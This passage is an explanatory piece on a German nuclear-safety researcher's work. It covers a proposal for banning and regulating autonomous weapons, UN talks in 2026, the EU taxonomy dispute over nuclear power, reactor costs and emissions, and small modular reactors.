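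The second concerns *abuse*. The three predict that the most powerful users will want machines that can break rules without consequences. They compare such weapons with other deniable forces, including the unidentified pro-Russian troops in Crimea in 2014. They also fear that governments will misuse the theorem by excusing a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. The theorem does not support that excuse, because it does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

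Finally, they believe that once such weapons exist, nobody will be able to contain them, so the best choice is never to develop them. This is preventive arms control, the approach that Englert knew from IANUS. These premises are plausible, but they are political and legal claims that would be about as convincing without Proposition 10. The historical examples also show that governments can deny responsibility without robots, though autonomous weapons would make this easier.

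### The proposed rules

The three also proposed rules for intelligent machines in general, but stressed that these do not justify autonomous weapons. They started from five principles that a British robotics meeting drew up in 2010 and wanted to turn them from wishes into obligations. The first principle opposes robots designed mainly to kill "except in the interests of national security", an exception that fits badly with a ban.

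Their main additions were:

- *Identification.* Every autonomous weapon would carry a sign recognisable from a distance, as the Third Geneva Convention requires of some combatants. Every AI would have a unique identifier giving its nation, manufacturer and model.
- *A legal custodian.* An authority would register a person responsible for each robot, much as it registers cars. Only governments could own autonomous weapons, and civilians would need a licence for other intelligent machines.
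- *Type approval.* Manufacturers would need official approval for each model. The authority would consider its predictive power, its physical abilities, its sensors and connections, and how far humans can control it.
- *Formal verification.* The manufacturer would supply a precise specification, the software and a proof, checkable by computer, that the software meets the specification.
- *Signed logs.* The machine would record events like a flight recorder and sign each entry with a secret key built into its hardware. Anyone could read the log, but nobody could alter an entry without detection.

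Formal verification is the most interesting of these because it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so nobody has to judge every possible program. Signed logs would help investigators, although a signature shows only that an entry came from the machine, not that its sensors were right. Registration would be least effective against the secret users whom the three fear most, since those users would not register.

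Verification has made less progress with systems that learn from data. In 2026 researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, for instance that small changes to an image will not change how the network classifies it, but they cannot prove that a drone will always recognise a civilian. Large networks are hard to analyse, and nobody can specify mathematically how every civilian might look to a camera. Software could therefore be proved to meet its specification and still fail to recognise a civilian whose appearance the specification doesn't cover.

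### International talks

The talks of November 2026 still produced no treaty on autonomous weapons. In September, 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The November talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, writes Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for such rules, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that "elaborate" replaced it. The final agreement is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more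 talks* (2026).

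## What does he do at the Öko-Institut?

Englert assesses the safety, proliferation risks and prospects of nuclear plants, mostly for German authorities. In 2021 he co-wrote a critique of the argument that nuclear power should count as sustainable under EU rules. His later reports conclude that new reactors, including small ones, would come too late and be too expensive to do much for the climate.

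In December 2025 the Öko-Institut still listed him as a senior researcher in its Nuclear Engineering and Facility Safety division. He is also one of twelve authors from the institute on a report published in May 2026. They finished it in October 2025, so it does not prove that he still holds the post in late 2026, but nothing suggests he has left.

### The division and its clients

The division analyses the safety of nuclear plants, investigates unusual events in them, helps to draft regulations, and advises on radiation protection, decommissioning and waste. The Öko-Institut's *Referenzen Nukleartechnik & Anlagensicherheit*, which covers projects up to December 2023, shows that much of Englert's work there is routine. He contributed to a series of reviews of operating experience in German reactors, which looked for lessons that applied to more than one plant. He also ran simulations for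 the conversion of FRM-II, the Munich reactor he had studied in his thesis. The federal environment ministry commissioned both projects through the reactor safety organisation GRS.

Other clients include state governments and BASE, the federal office that oversees nuclear waste management. The division also works for opponents of nuclear power such as Greenpeace.

Christoph Pistner, who heads the division, is also an IANUS alumnus. He has served as deputy head of the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the environment ministry, and the Öko-Institut lists non-proliferation among his fields. He and Englert co-wrote most of the reports described below.

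In January 2025 the institute moved its consultancy work into a subsidiary, Oeko-Institut Consult GmbH, and kept research projects in the original non-profit association. Englert's staff page lists both organisations. According to *All in flux*, the institute's annual report for 2025, they had 223 staff in total, 49 of them in Darmstadt.

### An institute founded by opponents of nuclear power

The Öko-Institut grew out of the protests against a nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Its founders wanted to support the anti-nuclear movement with rigorous analysis and scientific advice, as its former chief executive Michael Sailer recalls in the institute's *A twilight technology*. Officials began to take it seriously after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1990 it took part in a safety assessment of the Greifswald plant. Sailer says this assessment led to the closure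 of all East German reactors.

Still, the institute opposes nuclear power. It subtitled its magazine issue *Goodbye, nuclear power* (2023) "Unsustainable, uneconomical and high-risk". Its position is a good reason to check the assumptions in its reports, especially where the choice of data could change the result, but it does not make the results wrong. Some of them are inconvenient for opponents of nuclear power. In the 2026 report, nuclear power's estimated greenhouse gas emissions are close to those of wind and well below those of solar panels.

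### The EU taxonomy

The EU taxonomy is the European Union's list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. It affects which investments can be sold as green, but it doesn't forbid any activity. An activity qualifies if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change, and does no significant harm to the other five, which include protecting water and biodiversity.

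Nuclear power emits little greenhouse gas, so the dispute was mainly about the "do no significant harm" test. The European Commission's expert group could not reach a conclusion, and the Commission turned to its own science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). In March 2021 the JRC reported finding no scientific evidence that nuclear energy does more harm to health or the environment than other electricity sources already on the list.

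Englert co-wrote the institute's reply, commissioned by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party. The JRC itself began under the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement to develop nuclear energy in Europe, according to the trade journal atw's interview with the JRC's director for nuclear safety, *Interview mit Dr. Ulla Engelmann* (2025).

The institute's first objection concerned *severe accidents*. It said the JRC had reviewed very little of the literature and looked only at death rates and maximum consequences, without counting the people who have to leave their homes, the land that stays contaminated for decades or the economic damage. This is a strong objection, because evacuation saves lives by displacing people, and a count of deaths doesn't include the harm of displacement.

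The institute also argued that the risk of a severe accident was enough by itself to rule out the label "sustainable". That goes too far, because the same argument would exclude large dams. Hydropower is on the list even though the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam killed tens of thousands. The JRC at least compared energy sources with one another, but the legal test is whether an activity does significant harm, not whether it does more harm than the alternatives.

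The second objection, on proliferation, was closest to Englert's own field. The JRC had largely left the subject to existing treaties and controls. Englert replied that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic for people and the environment, so an assessment that ignored proliferation was incomplete. He is right about nuclear policy in general, but the point is weaker as an objection to listing every nuclear plant, because a new power station in France, which already has nuclear weapons, would do little to bring another country closer to a bomb.

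Ben Wealer of TU Berlin, not Englert, analysed the third issue, *waste*. The institute's general position is that high-level waste needs safe storage for up to a million years and that few countries have made much progress towards a repository. The German nuclear industry association KernD replies in *Positions & Debate* that projects in Finland, Sweden and Switzerland show that safe disposal is technically feasible.

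The Commission sided with the JRC. In March 2022 it added nuclear power to the taxonomy under certain conditions, which have applied since January 2023. For instance, new plants need a construction permit by 2045, and their country must have a plan for a high-level waste repository that will operate by 2050. An attempt to block the decision failed in the European Parliament. Germany also rejected the classification, but Pistner wanted the country to argue its case more forcefully abroad, according to the Öko-Institut's *No renaissance*.

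Austria sued, but in September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case and held that the Commission had taken sufficient account of severe accidents and high-level waste. The judges checked whether the Commission had stayed within its powers and made no obvious error, so they did not decide which experts had the better science. The ruling could be appealed on points of law.

### Nuclear power and the climate

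The report published in May 2026 supplies some of the figures that the institute had found missing from the JRC's work. In *Climate and environmental impact of nuclear power*, Pistner, Englert and colleagues (2026) examined for the German Environment Agency what nuclear power could contribute to net-zero emissions by 2050. They compared five global energy models with the plans of individual countries. They also calculated emissions for 40 supply chains, from the uranium mine to the waste repository, and estimated costs from recent construction projects.

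Their answer was "not much". Nuclear power supplied 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and in the models its share in 2050 is between 0 and 9 percent. National plans would leave capacity roughly where it is now, or at best raise it by 24 percent. A group of countries has pledged to triple it. According to the Öko-Institut's *Nuclear energy is not a viable option*, that would require around 30 gigawatts of new capacity every year for 25 years, whereas the world has typically added less than 10 a year over the past three decades.

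Emissions were low for most supply chains, at 5 to 15 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 10 for wind and 50 for solar panels. Uranium mining usually accounted for the largest share.

The case against new reactors is therefore mainly about time and money. Pistner and colleagues estimated that electricity from new European reactors cost 15.0 to 19.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, compared with global averages of 3.6 cents for onshore wind and 5.3 cents for solar. They calculated that using nuclear power instead of coal in Europe would cost an extra 102 to 158 euros per tonne of emissions avoided, whereas wind and solar were often already cheaper than coal.

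This comparison probably favors renewables. The nuclear figures come from Europe and North America because the authors lacked reliable data for China and Russia, where 39 of the 62 reactors under construction are located. The cost of generating a kilowatt-hour also excludes the storage or backup needed when there is little wind or sun. This is KernD's main argument for nuclear power, which generates electricity regardless of the weather and supplied 23.3 percent of the EU's electricity in 2024.

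Pistner and colleagues reply that reactors are poorly suited to complementing wind and solar. Operators can vary a reactor's output within limits, but 80 to 85 percent of the cost of its electricity is capital cost, so every idle hour makes the electricity it does produce more expensive. This is a good argument against using reactors as backup, but it applies less to a grid in which they run constantly and cover part of the demand.

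The chapter on severe accidents takes up the measures that the JRC had left out:

- *Displacement.* Chernobyl and Fukushima together forced about 500,000 people to leave their homes, or 25 for every year that a reactor somewhere in the world has operated.
- *Waste.* The clean-up after Fukushima produced about 22 million cubic metres of contaminated soil. Spread over all the nuclear electricity ever generated, that is two to four times as much low-level waste as normal operation produces.
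- *Cost.* Total damage of 100 billion to 1,000 billion dollars would add 0.1 to 1 cent to each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity generated so far. For Japan alone, Fukushima adds 1.2 to 7.5 cents.

Accidents therefore add little to the price of nuclear power when averaged over the whole world, but the country where one happens bears a much heavier burden.

The authors are more specific about proliferation than the institute was in 2021. They write that civil reactors themselves are not prone to proliferation, and that the danger lies in the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. By their figures, enriching uranium to the 3 to 5 percent used in power stations takes two-thirds of the work needed to produce highly enriched uranium. Enriching it to 19.75 percent, just inside the low-enriched range, takes over 95 percent of that work. A country with its own enrichment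 plant and a stock of such fuel would therefore have a considerable head start.

### New and small reactors

Englert also worked on two studies for BASE about reactors that their developers present as a new approach. The later one, from 2024, examined the development status, safety and regulation of what BASE called "so-called novel" designs. Most of these use gas, molten salt or a liquid metal such as sodium or lead as the coolant instead of water. On its project list, the institute names Pistner and Englert as the researchers.

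The earlier study, from 2021, assessed the safety and risks of small modular reactors (SMRs), which usually generate up to 300 megawatts, less than a third of the output of a large modern plant. Developers hope to make them cheaper through series production. Pistner, Englert and three colleagues at the institute worked with TU Berlin and the consultancy Physikerbüro Bremen. They found that SMRs have the same basic problems as large reactors, with improvements in some areas at best. Manufacturers would have to build thousands of them to make them economical, and large numbers would increase the overall risk.

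Englert drew on both studies in a talk in Linz, Austria, in November 2025. In the slides, *SMR*, Englert and Pistner (2025) describe "a renaissance of announcements" but not of nuclear energy. They do not expect reactors without water cooling to contribute much electricity before 2050, though they accept that someone may build a few. They attribute the delay mainly to unsolved technical problems. Lead coolant, for instance, corrodes components and can solidify, and its weight makes earthquake protection harder. Gas-cooled reactors can shed heat without pumps, but air or water leaking in creates other dangers, including graphite fires. Their judgment that such reactors have failed so far is harsh, given that a modern gas-cooled plant has operated in China since 2023.

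They consider water-cooled SMRs the least risky to develop because the industry knows the technology, but they were sceptical about the Rolls-Royce design planned for Temelín in the Czech Republic. At 470 megawatts, it is large for an SMR, and they thought its price of 1.8 billion pounds barely tenable. They also pointed out that its "passive" cooling needs active components, and that after a meltdown someone would have to intervene by hand to keep the molten core inside the reactor vessel.

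The talk also cites forecasts by the International Energy Agency, which expects at most 40 gigawatts of SMRs by 2050 under present conditions. The agency thinks 190 gigawatts, almost half of today's nuclear capacity, is possible with strong political support and much lower construction costs. Englert and Pistner doubt that costs will fall. KernD expects the first commercial SMRs in the 2030s and wants Germany to keep the expertise to assess and help develop them.

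Englert and Pistner were most worried about how start-ups now finance reactors. The American company Oklo had reached a stock market value of $20 billion without a licence for its design. They compared this way of funding a high-risk technology to how AI is funded. They argued that investors were blaming regulators for delays that mostly had technical or economic causes. They also criticised four orders that President Trump issued in May 2025 to speed up reactor testing and reorganise the US nuclear regulator, and asked whether Europe would follow.
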